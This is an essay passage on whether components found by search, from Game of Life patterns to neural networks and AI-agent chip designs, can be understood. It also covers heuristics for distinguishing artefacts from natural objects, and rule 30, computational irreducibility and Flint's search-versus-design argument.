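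The first gun, from 1970, was partly found and partly built. People running a small starting pattern noticed a fragment at step 785, which they named the queen bee. It behaved in an orderly way for a while, then fell apart. They discovered that two fixed blocks kept it shuttling back and forth, and that two queen bees produced a new glider each time they collided. Two more guns on similar principles followed within a year, but nobody found another until 1990. Spaceships had a similar gap, which ended in 1989 when somebody invented a systematic way to search for them.

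In the 1990s, enthusiasts turned to construction. Using parts known since the early 1970s, they built a pattern that generates the prime numbers and another that simulates the Game of Life itself, with a block of 499 by 499 cells representing each cell. In the 2000s the emphasis moved back to search, as people with access to more computers ran billions and then trillions of random starting patterns. Wolfram analysed the descriptions of recently recorded structures and concluded that search has become the main way of finding new ones, although he gives the proportions only in a chart.

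So the trend in the mix of found and built structures reversed more than once, partly because computers got cheaper. Search now leads partly because of how the enthusiasts count, as well. They record anything they think deserves a name, and many have spent their time filling in tables, such as the smallest known oscillator for each length of cycle, a task that suits searching. A tiny oscillator counts as one structure, the same as a machine that took someone months to build.

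Wolfram found that most parts in Game of Life patterns from any year date from the game's very early days. The most common part is the eater, a small fixed pattern that can absorb a glider. It appears far more often in constructions than in the debris of random starts. In the early years most new patterns contained no older parts, but later more and more of them did. Search and construction can evidently grow together, because over the same period the number of new parts per new pattern gradually rose, which Wolfram attributes to search, and more patterns came to contain many parts, which he attributes to construction.

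Found parts and built machines grow together because builders can use a part they can't explain. In the Game of Life, early devices for reflecting gliders worked only if the glider arrived at exactly the right moment, which made large machines very awkward to build. In 2013 enthusiasts completed the "snark", which reflects a glider whenever it arrives. They combined parts of an unsuccessful design from around 1998 with a fixed pattern, found by search, that Wolfram describes as "hard-to-explain-why-it-works". A builder turning a glider around a corner only needs to know where it comes out and how long it takes. In Flint's terms, the snark is a good abstraction layer with an incomprehensible part inside. The step from finding to building can also be very quick. On 8 February 2025 somebody found an oscillator with a cycle of 80 steps, and later that day enthusiasts used it to build the most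 compact spaceship gun so far.

Construction can also go much further than search. One challenge among enthusiasts is to make a small pattern that lasts as long as possible before every cell turns white. A search of nearly 10¹⁶ random patterns of 16 by 16 cells found none that lasted longer than 1,413 steps. In 2022 somebody constructed a pattern within 32 by 32 cells that lasts 30,274. The larger square makes the comparison a bit unfair, but the smaller one has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible patterns. The search covered roughly one in 10⁶¹ of them, and no amount of computing would have raised that share much. The constructor could get further by planning when the parts would meet.

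The game is a hobby with free materials and no customers, so we can't use its history to predict what share of aircraft parts will come from search. But it does show that construction can continue even when search takes little effort. Search may supply most new parts while people go on assembling them into machines they understand at the level of the parts. However, early enthusiasts wanted components simple and predictable enough for engineering, and, as Wolfram complained in 2002, they generally treated complex behaviour as a nuisance. Their habits may have favoured construction for longer than the game required.

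### Where engineers search now

In his 2012 essay *Looking to the Future of A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram expected dramatic progress within "the next decade or two" in applying his methods to all sorts of technology. He thought the most obvious everyday examples might at first be the shapes of buildings, and he also predicted "algorithmic drugs" that would compute how to act inside the body. Search spread in the following years, but mainly through the training of neural networks, which are now by far the most familiar components found by search.

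Search is also used less conspicuously in other fields. People who need fast code can use an autotuner to try many versions of a routine on the machine it will run on and keep the fastest. Materials scientists use computers to rank large numbers of possible compounds by calculated properties before anyone makes one. Engineers have used search to find antenna designs and optical chip layouts, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms by having language models rewrite programs.

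In computer architecture, the planning of how a processor and its memory work together, a form of search called design-space exploration has been routine for some time. An engineer decides which choices to leave open, such as the sizes of the memory caches, and a program looks for the combination that scores best in a simulator. *ArchEval* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents (language models that can run tools and act on the results) could take over more of the architect's job. It set 20 design problems and tested each agent with three levels of help. With full help, the agent got a prepared workflow and could test one design after another in the simulator. With less, it got the simulator's source code and had to set up its own experiments. With the least, it got a description of the workload and had to choose a design without running a simulator.

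One of the problems concerned a cache, a small, fast memory that must constantly discard data to make room for more. The agent had to write a short program that decides what to discard, and the score was the number of instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle. With full help, all four agents matched or beat the reference designs overall. With the least help, only one did, which combined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the company's Codex coding tool. It beat the reference design on 65% of the problems, and its performance averaged 1.21 times the reference. But it passed only 15% of the checks on whether it could predict how designs would perform.

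Wang and colleagues concluded that the agents were useful assistants for optimisation but not yet autonomous architects. Each agent attempted each problem only once per level of help, and newer models may well do better. The role people played matters more for Wolfram's claim. When the agents did well, people had already chosen the objective, decided what the agent could change, and supplied a simulator to judge the results. Wang and colleagues argue that a search over a narrowly defined space would not naturally produce some of the field's big advances, such as storing a neural network's numbers at lower precision, because somebody first has to think of changing the space.

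The cache problem also shows that artefacts are becoming harder to classify. The agent's answer is a C++ program, which an engineer can read. It is close to a designed part if she accepts it because she sees why it should work, but it is a found component if she accepts it because it got the best score. The code is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the finished chip which one happened.

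### What would a measure count?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of technology as a whole comes from search, now or in the past. Wolfram's claim that the share is growing is plausible for the period since about 2012, mainly because of the spread of neural networks. It is much less obviously true for the period since 1800, because that means comparing today's chips and drugs with a world full of traditional recipes.

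A proper measure would need a rule for deciding which parts count as found. The best available rule is probably Christiano's question of whether an artefact works because of the story of how it works or because of the evaluation, but somebody would have to answer it for thousands of components. Often they would need records of why an engineer chose one version over another, which most companies don't keep or won't publish.

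The measure would also need a unit. Suppose a car has 9,999 designed parts and one trained network that decides when to brake. By number of parts, 0.01% of the car is found. By cost, the figure might be a few per cent. If we count the decisions to brake, it is 100%. All three are valid, but the last is more relevant to safety, and the first to whether mechanics can repair the car.

A designed drug factory may depend on a found catalyst, and a found program may run on a designed chip. If one found component were enough to make the whole product count as found, nearly everything would count already, since engineers eat food grown with fertiliser made using Mittasch's catalyst. It would be more sensible to count components separately and to distinguish new components from those already in use. Researchers could then take a sample of products from, say, 1950, 1990 and 2025, divide each product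 in the same way, and ask why its makers adopted each part. Even this might not settle much, because counts of first-in-class drugs covered only about a hundred cases with good public records, and their figures for phenotypic screening still differ by a factor of more than three.

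## Is the simpler-looking of two objects usually the human-made one?

Companies rarely keep records of why they adopted a part, so it would help if people could tell how an object came about by looking at it. Wolfram addressed part of this problem in his 2011 talk. Given an artefact and a natural system, he said, "it's a good heuristic that the one that looks simpler is the artifact". He argued that nature, unlike engineers, isn't limited to rules that people understand, so it easily produces complexity.

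A canal and a river fit the rule, and so do a brick wall and a hedge. A car and a pebble don't, because the pebble looks far simpler. Wolfram reported no test of the rule and did not say how to choose the pairs, though the choice greatly affects how often the rule holds. The rule seems to work best on objects of similar size that do similar things, such as an aeroplane and a bird. Wolfram only called it a heuristic, so a few exceptions wouldn't refute it, but it would be useful to know how common they are.

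### Monod's program for Martians

The French biologist Jacques Monod had tried to turn a similar idea into instructions for a computer four decades earlier. In *El azar y la necesidad*, the Spanish edition of *Chance and Necessity*, Monod (1970) asked whether a program could pick out artefacts on a planet whose inhabitants might want to make anything. The program could not rely on knowing the objects' purpose, so he gave it two criteria based on form. The first was regularity, because physical forces almost never give natural objects flat surfaces, straight edges, right angles or exact symmetry. The second, which he thought more decisive, was repetition, because makers with a recurring purpose produce many near-copies of the same object.

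Monod then imagined that Martians had built the machine and landed it in the forest of Fontainebleau, near the village of Barbizon. It would correctly class the houses as artefacts and the rocks as natural, but it would also class any quartz crystals among the pebbles as artefacts. A crystal has flat faces because its atoms form a simple repeating arrangement. Monod thought this mistake would be easy to correct, since scientists know all the possible crystal structures and could give the machine a list.

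The machine would also put a wild bees' nest in the same class as the houses, because the cells of the honeycomb are geometrically simple and repetitive. That is partly right, because bees do build the nest, although Monod believed that they do so automatically and without a conscious plan. If the machine then examined the bees, it would find that each one is symmetrical and that details such as the number and position of the hairs on the abdomen are almost identical from bee to bee. It would therefore classify the bees as artefacts too, and conclude that Earth had a much more advanced industry than Mars.

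Wolfram's rule does better than Monod's program on the bee because it ignores repetition. A bee looks more complex than a house, so the rule correctly classes the house as the artefact. It does no better on crystals or honeycomb. In *Theme and Variation*, the sculptor Peter Randall-Page (2013) pointed out that the hexagonal packing of honeycomb also occurs in the Giant's Causeway, and attributed such shared forms to the same physical laws. The Causeway's columns formed when lava cooled and cracked, and they are not crystals, so a list of crystal structures would not cover all the natural exceptions.

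These cases are consistent with Wolfram's explanation, which requires only that engineers choose from a narrower range of rules than occurs in nature. Nature's range includes the simple rules too, so some natural objects should look simple.

Monod also considered letting the program analyse what objects do, but thought the results would be even more misleading. It would find that horses and cars are both suited to moving fast, though over different ground, and that an eye and a camera both have a lens, a diaphragm and light-sensitive pigments. He concluded that the program would need to study how each object was formed. Outside forces shape an artefact, whereas a living thing gets its structure from interactions inside itself. This criterion separates a camera from an eye, but it puts the camera in the same class as most rocks, and crystals in the same class as living things.

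### Paley's watch

Wolfram treats complexity as evidence that an object is natural, but the English clergyman William Paley made nearly the opposite inference in *Natural Theology* (1802). He argued that someone who finds a stone on a heath may suppose that it has always been there, but someone who finds a watch must conclude that somebody made it. The watch has many parts, and it would not tell the time if they were shaped or arranged differently. Paley reasoned in the same way about eyes and concluded that they had a divine designer.

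Paley and Wolfram meant different things by complexity. For Paley, an object is complex if it has many parts that fit together to do something, and most other arrangements of those parts would not do it. For Wolfram, an object is complex if nobody can see a short way to summarise its appearance or behaviour. A watch is complex in Paley's sense but simple in Wolfram's, because its wheels are circles with evenly spaced teeth and its hands turn at steady speeds. A stone has no parts that need to fit together, but a full description of its rough surface would be very long. Both men would therefore correctly choose the watch as the artefact.

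Paley and Wolfram would disagree about an eye, which is complex in both senses. Paley would say that somebody designed it, while Wolfram, comparing it with a camera, would say that the eye is the natural object. Wolfram's answer is better because natural selection explains eyes. But Paley had noticed something real. The biologist Richard Dawkins, quoted in *On the Origin of Samples* (Yampolskiy, 2016), held that living things appear to have been designed for a purpose, and that an engineer can usually work out a designed object's purpose from its structure. Natural selection is a kind of search, because it generates variants and keeps those that reproduce best. Paley's kind of complexity is therefore good evidence that either search or design produced an object, but we can't use it to determine which.

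### What "looks simpler" could mean

One measure of an object's simplicity is its description length, the size of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of it. Nobody has a general method for finding that program, so researchers often use the size of the description after compression as a rough substitute.

Fractal dimension measures roughness instead. To estimate it for a photograph, we can treat the brightness of each point as its height, cover the resulting surface with small boxes, and count how many more we need as the boxes shrink. If the surface is smooth, halving the width of the boxes multiplies the count by 2² = 4, so the dimension is 2. If the surface is so rough that it almost fills the space around it, halving the width multiplies the count by nearly 2³ = 8, so the dimension is close to 3. Constantikes, who worked on detecting targets in sensor images, explained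 that the dimension is a whole number for an aircraft made of simple curved surfaces, but may not be for the surface of the sea.

Psychologists have studied what looks complex to people. Sun and Firestone (2021), in *Curious Objects*, cite a 1957 study in which the number of sides accounted for most of the variation in how complex people rated simple shapes. But two shapes with the same number of sides can look very different in complexity, so Sun and Firestone measured a shape's skeleton, the branching line that runs along the middle of its parts. A shape scores higher if its skeleton has more branches or if the branches bend more. People found complex shapes among simple ones more easily than simple shapes among complex ones, and they chose to look at complex shapes for longer. They evidently notice complexity quickly and without much thought, which Wolfram's rule depends on.

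These measures can rank the same objects differently. Take four pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, with each pixel in one of 256 shades of grey. The first is plain grey, and the second fades steadily from one corner to the opposite one. For the third, somebody picks each pixel's shade by tossing a coin eight times. The fourth uses the binary digits of π, eight to a pixel. Each picture contains 256 × 256 × 8 = 524,288 bits.

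| Picture | Shortest description | Fractal dimension | Outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain grey | one shade | 2.02 | square |
| Steady fade | a short formula | 2.04 | square |
| Coin tosses | almost certainly close to 524,288 bits | 2.92 | square |
| Digits of π | a short program | probably about 2.92 | square |

The first three dimensions are box-counting estimates for images of these kinds, taken from a 1994 dissertation by Brian Cooper, an engineer at the University of Louisville. *Stable Feature Extraction in Aerial Reconnaissance Images*, by his supervisor Chenoweth (1998), reprinted the dissertation. The last dimension is a guess, based on the digits of π passing the usual statistical tests for randomness. The π picture belongs with the plain one by description length but with the coin tosses by fractal dimension. The skeleton measure gives all four the same score because it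 depends only on the outline.

Most people would see the last two pictures as the same grey static, although a short mathematical procedure can produce one of them. Yampolskiy describes a measure that tries to capture this difference, called logical depth, which is the amount of work needed to produce something from its most plausible cause. Coin tosses need very little work per digit, while the digits of π have to be calculated. Logical depth would not separate artefacts from nature either, since a living thing is the product of a very long process. Wolfram's rule is about how things look, so it depends on which regularities people can see.

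### Buildings from the air

Engineers have tested something close to the rule on aerial photographs. *Fractal error for detecting man-made features in aerial images* (Cooper, 1994) proposed finding human-made features by measuring how badly they fit a mathematical model of natural texture. The US Navy was funding related research because the Tomahawk cruise missile navigated by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Mission planners wanted landmarks that looked the same in every season, which favoured buildings over trees because buildings change less.

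In the model, the average difference in brightness between two points grows with the distance *d* between them as *k* × *d*ᴴ, where *k* and *H* are constants for that texture. The computer takes a square of 5 by 5 pixels and compares the centre pixel with the others, which lie at five different distances from it. It finds the *k* and *H* that fit best, then calculates how far the real differences are from the formula. In Chenoweth's example, the formula predicted an average difference of about 69 at a distance of two pixels, but the real one was about 52. The typical error over all five distances was 14.3. If errors in the rest of the photograph ranged from 0 to 15, this pixel would probably not belong to a natural texture.

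Cooper tried fractal error on photographs of one residential area, taken in April and October. It correctly identified around 60% to 70% of the pixels that belonged to buildings. A simpler texture measure called busyness managed 50% to 60%, and methods that detect edges managed 10% to 35%. But when he averaged the success rates for buildings and background, fractal error and busyness scored about the same, 60% to 70%. Random guessing would score 50%. Cooper set the cut-off for each method by eye and acknowledged that this was subjective.

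The photographs had about five times as many background pixels as building pixels. If the method got 65% of each right, out of every 600 pixels it would correctly mark 65 of the 100 building pixels as building and wrongly mark 175 of the 500 background ones. Only 27% of the marked pixels would belong to buildings. That is better than the 17% expected from chance, but far too low to recognise artefacts reliably.

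Cooper noted that the middle of a large, evenly coloured object fits the model well, as a very smooth texture, so the method mostly picks up the object's edges. It shows that human-made surfaces tend to have different statistics from natural ones, but not that they always look simpler. Later engineers used fractal measures as one clue among several. A patent for finding sea mines, *High order fractal feature extraction for classification of objects in images*, assumes that a smooth mine will be less fractal than the seabed, but does not rely on fractal dimension alone. *Identification of man-made regions in unmanned aerial vehicle imagery and videos* likewise combines fractal measures with ordinary brightness statistics.

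### Broken stones and regular pulses

Archaeologists have a harder version of the problem, because both the artefact and the natural object may be broken stones. In the late nineteenth century, Benjamin Harrison, a grocer in Kent, collected roughly chipped flints that he and others took for very early tools. Critics later showed that natural pressure and collisions could chip flint in much the same way, and most archaeologists now reject these "eoliths" as tools. To identify worked stone, they look for a consistent pattern of blows across many pieces and consider whether natural forces where the stones lay could have caused the damage. Even then, the maker may not have intended to make a tool, since wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil knock sharp flakes off stones by accident.

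A finished hand axe is more symmetrical than most broken flints, which supports Wolfram's rule. But the axe also has far more chipped surfaces than a pebble split in two, so it is more complex if we count surfaces, and a smooth river pebble looks simpler than both.

Radio astronomers have looked for regularity too. Natural radio sources mostly vary irregularly and cover a wide range of frequencies, so a steady signal in a narrow range might come from a transmitter. Space.com's *Little Green Men?* recounts how Jocelyn Bell, a doctoral student at Cambridge, noticed a source in 1967 that seemed to fit this description, pulsing every 1.337 seconds. Martin Ryle, who directed the observatory, told Time that the astronomers first thought another intelligence was trying to contact them. They half-jokingly called such sources LGMs, for "little green men".

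The astronomers gave up the idea because they found no sign of the slight frequency shifts that a planet's movement around its star would have caused, and because they found three more sources of the same kind. "Multiplicity suggests a natural phenomenon," said Antony Hewish, Bell's supervisor, who thought it far-fetched that intelligent beings had produced all of them. The sources were pulsars, which are small, very dense stars that sweep a beam of radiation around as they spin, an effect the American Physical Society compares to a lighthouse.

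Hewish's reasoning seems to conflict with Monod's, since Monod considered repetition the best evidence of a maker. But a thousand similar bricks in one place could easily have a single maker, while similar signals from stars far apart would require several civilisations to have had the same idea.

The pulsar also shows why a rule for choosing between two objects works badly in a search for rare artefacts. Wolfram's rule applies when we know that exactly one of the two is an artefact, and astronomers comparing radio sources don't know that. If one radio source in a million were artificial, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of the natural ones would produce about 10,000 false alarms for every real signal.

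### Artefacts that look like nature

Wolfram did not expect his rule to last, because he thought programs found by search could look as complex as anything in nature. In *A New Kind of Science*, he noted that traditional machines typically rely on simple repetitive motion, but he gave examples of systems that could meet even a simple requirement only through fairly complex behaviour.

Search removes the need to predict what each part will do, but it doesn't force the result to look complicated. A part found by search may still have to be cheap to make or fit inside a box. Evolutionary algorithms have produced some strangely bent antennas, but someone who wanted a straight one could restrict the search to straight shapes. If artefacts found by search looked exactly as complex as natural objects, the rule that the simpler-looking object is the human-made one would be right about half the time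 for them and would still work for designed artefacts.

Designed artefacts can also look complex. A good compression program removes the regularities from a message, since each one can be used to make the message shorter. The result looks much like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the method. An alien astronomer would therefore ignore a compressed signal, even if the engineers who produced it understood every step of the compression.

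The science fiction writer Karl Schroeder has proposed that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from nature, because efficient technology would produce little of the waste heat and stray signals that would reveal it. The astrophysicist Caleb Scharf went further in Nautilus' *Is Physical Law an Alien Intelligence?* (2016), speculating that advanced life might have moved into dark matter, the unseen material that seems to help hold galaxies together, or might even be part of what we take for the laws of physics. Schroeder's idea has a mechanism, since engineers do try to reduce waste. Scharf admitted that his possibilities might seem wholly untestable, and they are no reason to expect that human technology will come to look natural.

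Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, imagined giving scientists 50 naturally evolved organisms and 50 engineered ones to sort. He argued that the problem has no general solution if both origins are equally likely and both processes have unlimited computing resources. Most of the evidence fits either origin. Flightless birds have wings left over from flying ancestors, but aeroplanes have also kept ashtrays that nobody needs. Similar DNA may indicate common descent, but it could also indicate reuse, as similar code does in two versions of Windows. Gears and springs don't prove engineering either, because evolution has produced both.

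The limits of real processes can help show whether an organism was engineered. For example, natural evolution is an unlikely explanation for a complex organism that appeared in a very short time. Genetic engineers can also write a readable message into an organism's DNA, and inspectors can compare its genes with a database of known modifications. None of these methods depends on the organism looking simple. Yampolskiy counts an organism as engineered if an intentional agent contributed to it in any way. By that definition, a microbe that a laboratory bred by repeated selection is engineered, even though it may look like a wild one.

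### Looking simple and being legible

Even if the rule always worked, it would not tell us how well anyone understands the artefact. A modern microchip looks very complex under a microscope, but trained people can use its documentation to explain most of its parts, as they can with the early processor in the Apple I. Anyone can draw the stones at Stonehenge, but a drawing doesn't explain what their arrangement was for. Wolfram mentions Stonehenge as a human-made structure in which it is unclear which features had a purpose.

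Doctors have treated bipolar disorder with lithium since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers still disagree about why it works. The active ingredient is a single charged atom, about as simple as a drug can get. Chemists can describe that atom in great detail, but an explanation of why it works as a treatment would have to be mostly about the brain.

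## Why would search produce things nobody understands?

Wolfram and Flint have both argued that search will produce many more things that, like lithium, work although nobody knows why. Wolfram attributes this to computational irreducibility. Flint argues that legible artefacts are rare among those that would do a given job, and that a search that scores only performance has nothing to steer it towards them.

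### Rule 30 by hand

Rule 30, the cellular automaton behind Wolfram's argument, fits into one formula:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

Left, centre and right are the three cells above the new one, with 1 for black and 0 for white. OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. Start with a single 1 and 0s on both sides. The cell directly below the 1 becomes 0 XOR (1 OR 0) = 1. The cell to its left becomes 0 XOR (0 OR 1) = 1, and the cell to its right becomes 1 XOR (0 OR 0) = 1, so the second row is 111. In the third row, the middle cell has three 1s above it and becomes 1 XOR (1 OR 1) = 0. Carrying on in this way gives the first five rows, which match the list in MathWorld's *Rule 30*:

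```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

Some of this pattern is easy to predict. Both end cells are always 1, because the formula turns 0, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 0 into 1. From the second row on, the second cell from the left is 0 XOR (1 OR anything), which is always 1. From the third row on, the third cell is 1 XOR (1 OR anything), which is always 0. The fourth cell is then 1 XOR (0 OR the fourth cell of the row above), so it flips from each row to the next. It is 1 in the fourth row and every even-numbered row after that, so we can tell that the millionth row begins 1101 without computing the rows before it.

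Diagonal strips like these repeat all the way down the left side. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, found that the boundary between the repeating strips and the random-looking part moves left by an average of 0.252 cells per row over about 100,000 rows. The pattern's left edge moves by one cell per row, so the repeating strips take up about three-quarters of the left half.

The centre column is much harder. It begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and nobody knows a quick way to continue it. Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for the answers to three questions:

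- Does the column ever settle into a repeating cycle?
- Do black and white occur equally often in the long run?
- Does finding the *n*th cell always take an amount of work that grows at least in proportion to *n*?

All three are still open. Wolfram reported that the first billion cells contain no cycle, and that 500,025,038 of them are black and 499,974,962 are white. The difference of 50,076 is unremarkable, since the numbers of heads and tails in a billion coin tosses typically differ by about 32,000. He also ran many statistical tests and found no departure from randomness, and he tried without success to train a neural network to predict the column.

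However, a long run without a cycle does not prove that one will never appear. Wolfram found another cellular automaton, with four colours, whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays the same colour for at least the next million.

Mathematicians have proved a few things. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns of rule 30 can both become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that the formula also works sideways:

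left = new XOR (centre OR right)

Anyone who knows two neighbouring columns can therefore work out the column to their left, then the next one, and so on. If both columns settled into a cycle, every column to their left would follow the same cycle from the same row onwards. But a column far enough to the left stays white for longer than that cycle and then turns black when the edge of the pattern reaches it, so two neighbouring columns cannot both settle into a cycle. Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no single column can settle permanently on black or on white. Nobody has ruled out that the centre column settles into a longer cycle, even one that just alternates between black and white.

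### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram explains rule 30's behaviour with a hypothesis that he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He treats any process, including the weather, as a computation that turns an input into an output. People might expect more complicated rules to produce more sophisticated computations. Wolfram holds instead that there is a low threshold, and that any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple has already passed it and is doing computations as sophisticated as any other system's. His case that found artefacts will be hard to understand then has four steps:

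1. Almost every system that does not behave in an obviously simple way is equally sophisticated as a computer.
2. This includes people and their machines, so people have no advantage over such a system and can learn what it will do only by tracing its steps. This is computational irreducibility.
3. Such systems are common among possible programs, so people who search will often adopt them.
4. People do not understand an artefact whose behaviour they can't work out in advance.

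The principle is unproved, though it has had some successes. It implies that systems with complicated behaviour should usually be universal, meaning they can carry out any computation given the right starting input. Rule 110, a close relative of rule 30, is universal. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, 2026) showed that three even simpler rules, each trivial alone, can reproduce rule 110 when they alternate along the row. In 2007 Wolfram offered a prize for settling whether a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) with only two states and three colours was universal, and within months somebody proved that it was.

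Rule 30 might not be universal. The proof that rule 110 is universal builds a computer from recognisable structures that move through the pattern, and Wolfram concedes that rule 30 has no obvious structures of this kind.

The principle also fails as a law about every possible system. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved that some problems are too hard for any computer to solve in general, yet strictly easier than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A system that generated the answers to such a problem would be neither simple nor universal. Wolfram's defenders can reply that mathematicians had to construct these examples on purpose and nobody has come across one by running simple programs. That makes the principle reasonable as a rule of thumb, but not enough to establish that understanding is impossible in a particular case.

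### Does equal power rule out shortcuts?

Even if the principle is true, irreducibility does not follow from it directly. Two computers can perform the same computations, but one may need far fewer steps for a given job. A universal system can also behave very simply. Rule 110, for example, turns an all-white row into another all-white row, so every later row in that run is predictable. Wolfram acknowledged in 2019 that universality is a claim about what some starting rows can do, so we can't infer from it what a particular row will do or how long its result takes to compute.

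Computer scientists have proved since the 1960s that some problems have no fast solution, so irreducible computations in roughly Wolfram's sense do exist. It is much harder to show that a given program is one of them. In arithmetic where only the remainder after dividing by two counts, rule 30's formula becomes

new = left + centre + right + (centre × right).

Without the last term, this is rule 150, whose pattern has a shortcut. To find the colour of a cell in the column next to the centre, someone can number the rows from one, write the row number in binary and count the zeros at the end. The cell is black if the count is odd and white otherwise. For the millionth row, this means checking 20 digits, whereas running the rule directly takes on the order of 10¹² cell updates.

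Nobody has found a shortcut like this for rule 30, and researchers have eliminated the simplest candidates. One kind of candidate is a machine that reads the row number one binary digit at a time, starting from the right, and whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine needs only four states to produce the centre column of rule 150. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that it would need at least 8,191 for rule 30. It might need infinitely many, but a different kind of shortcut could still exist. Wolfram doesn't doubt that someone could find the *n*th cell with fewer than the roughly *n*² updates that the direct method takes. His open question is whether the work can grow more slowly than *n*.

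People can also miss a lot of structure. Wolfram picked the two-state, three-colour Turing machine out of 2,985,984 because its behaviour looked complex. According to Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize*, he then found that much of this behaviour was easy to analyse, because it matched a cellular automaton that makes only regular nested patterns.

The more recent case comes from the Busy Beaver problem, in which researchers look for the Turing machine of a given size that runs longest before stopping. The Russian article *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge used the language model Gemini to study machines with six states. Their system found compact rules that skip many steps at a time for 11 machines that had no documented analysis, and it checked its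 proofs by computer. The researchers still don't know whether any of the 11 ever stops. The result suggests that we should be slow to call a program irreducible just because nobody has found a shortcut yet. It doesn't suggest that most programs have shortcuts, because the system looks for only one type of arithmetical pattern.

### Breaking a cipher made from rule 30

Structure can also matter in practice even when a pattern passes tests of randomness. In the 1980s Wolfram proposed using rule 30 to encrypt messages. The sender and receiver share a secret starting row of black and white cells, arranged in a circle. They both run rule 30 and use the successive colours in one column to scramble and unscramble the message. Wolfram suggested a circle of 127 cells, which has 2¹²⁷, or about 10³⁸, possible starting rows, far too many for an eavesdropper to try them all.

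*Analysis of Pseudo Random Sequences Generated by Cellular Automata* (Meier and Staffelbach, 1991) describes a much faster attack. The attack assumes that the eavesdropper already knows part of the message, so she can recover a stretch of the column that scrambled it. If she also knew the column to its right, she could use the sideways formula to fill in everything to the left until she had the whole secret row.

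Few neighbouring columns are compatible with the known one. When the centre cell is black, the formula gives the same result whatever the right-hand cell is, so many different starting rows produce the same neighbouring column. For a circle of 17 cells, Meier and Staffelbach found that an average of about 42 neighbouring columns fitted the known one, out of 131,072 conceivable sequences, and some of the 42 were much more likely than others. A random guess at the unknown cells can therefore be mostly wrong and still give the correct neighbouring column. The eavesdropper can fill in those cells at random, run rule 30 forwards to get a candidate for the neighbouring column, work sideways to a starting row, and check whether that row reproduces the column she knows.

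They tested the attack on 100 random keys at each of several sizes and averaged the number of guesses for the half they found fastest. The average was below 1,700 for keys of 120 and 130 cells and about 23,000 for keys of 200 cells. They extrapolated that a secure key would need about 1,000 cells.

The attack doesn't answer any of the prize questions. The eavesdropper recovers a hidden starting row, whereas everyone knows the starting row in the prize problems, and she has to run rule 30 for each guess. But the cipher's users would have been wrong, at the suggested key size, to rely on outsiders being unable to predict the column. Showing this required analysing the rule, which was possible because anyone can read it.

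### What irreducibility leaves people able to understand

Even if irreducible programs are common, whether search will often find them depends on what people are searching for. A search for random-number generators will favour programs like rule 30, because the goal is unpredictable output. A sorting program needs output that everyone can predict. Its method might still be irreducible, but we can't infer how common such methods are among sorting programs from how common they are among all programs. Wolfram does expect optimisation to favour complex behaviour. He also doesn't confine irreducibility to exhaustive search, since *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (Wolfram, 2026) relates it to natural selection in explaining the forms of living things.

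Designed artefacts can be irreducible too. Engineers deliberately make a modern cipher's output hard to predict without the key, though they can explain every step of the cipher. A programmer who writes a chess program by hand usually can't say what move it will make in a difficult position without running it. Wolfram noted that engineers typically rely on reducible behaviour, but if irreducibility makes an artefact illegible, some designed artefacts are illegible as well.

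The last step is the weakest, because irreducibility mainly limits prediction, which is only one kind of understanding. Rule 30's mechanism is still clear, and so is its purpose when used to generate random numbers, as Wolfram's company did for years. Mathematicians have proved general facts about its columns, and worked out the opening cells of the millionth row in a few lines of reasoning. But Rule 30 is hard to modify safely, since a person looking at the formula would not guess that removing one term makes the pattern regular. So an irreducible artefact can be legible for some purposes and not for others.

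### Flint's counting argument

In *Search versus design*, Flint gives an argument that doesn't depend on irreducibility. He asks the reader to imagine going through every text file that contains a valid Python program. Almost all would be a tangle, and it would take a very long time to reach one that would pass review at a software company. He thinks well-organised neural networks are similarly rare among those a given architecture allows. Since the objective rewards performance but not legibility, he expects a search to end up with a network that isn't well organised. He adds that even a search that started from a well-organised network would probably move further from such networks with each step.

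Flint gives no numbers, but a toy language makes the argument precise. Suppose it has two instructions, + to add one and − to subtract one, and a programmer wants a program of exactly ten instructions that adds two to any number. The program must contain six + and four −, in any order, so 10!/(6! × 4!) = 210 programs work, and all of them pass every possible test. Call a program tidy if all its + are together and all its − are together. Only two of the 210 are tidy, which is less than 1%. With 20 instructions, 167,960 programs work and still only two are tidy. A search that picked a working program at random would almost never pick a tidy one.

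The toy language also shows how drift could happen. Suppose we start with the tidy program ++++++−−−− and repeatedly swap two neighbouring instructions, choosing one of the nine pairs at random each time. The program still works after every swap, so selecting on score alone gives no reason to reject any of them. Eight of the nine first swaps exchange identical instructions and change nothing, but the ninth breaks up the tidy order. After many swaps, all 210 orders are about equally likely, and the program is tidy only about 1% of the time.

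Drift like this requires a search that keeps making changes that don't affect the score. A search that accepts only improvements would keep the original tidy program, since it already works perfectly. If a program can still improve, whether it becomes messier depends on whether the changes that improve its score also tend to make it less tidy. Flint assumes that a change that improves the score will very likely lead away from the well-organised networks, because there are so many other directions, but he doesn't prove it.

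Tidiness is also a poor definition of legibility. Only two of the 210 programs are tidy, but all of them become easy to understand once a reader thinks to subtract the number of − signs from the number of + signs.

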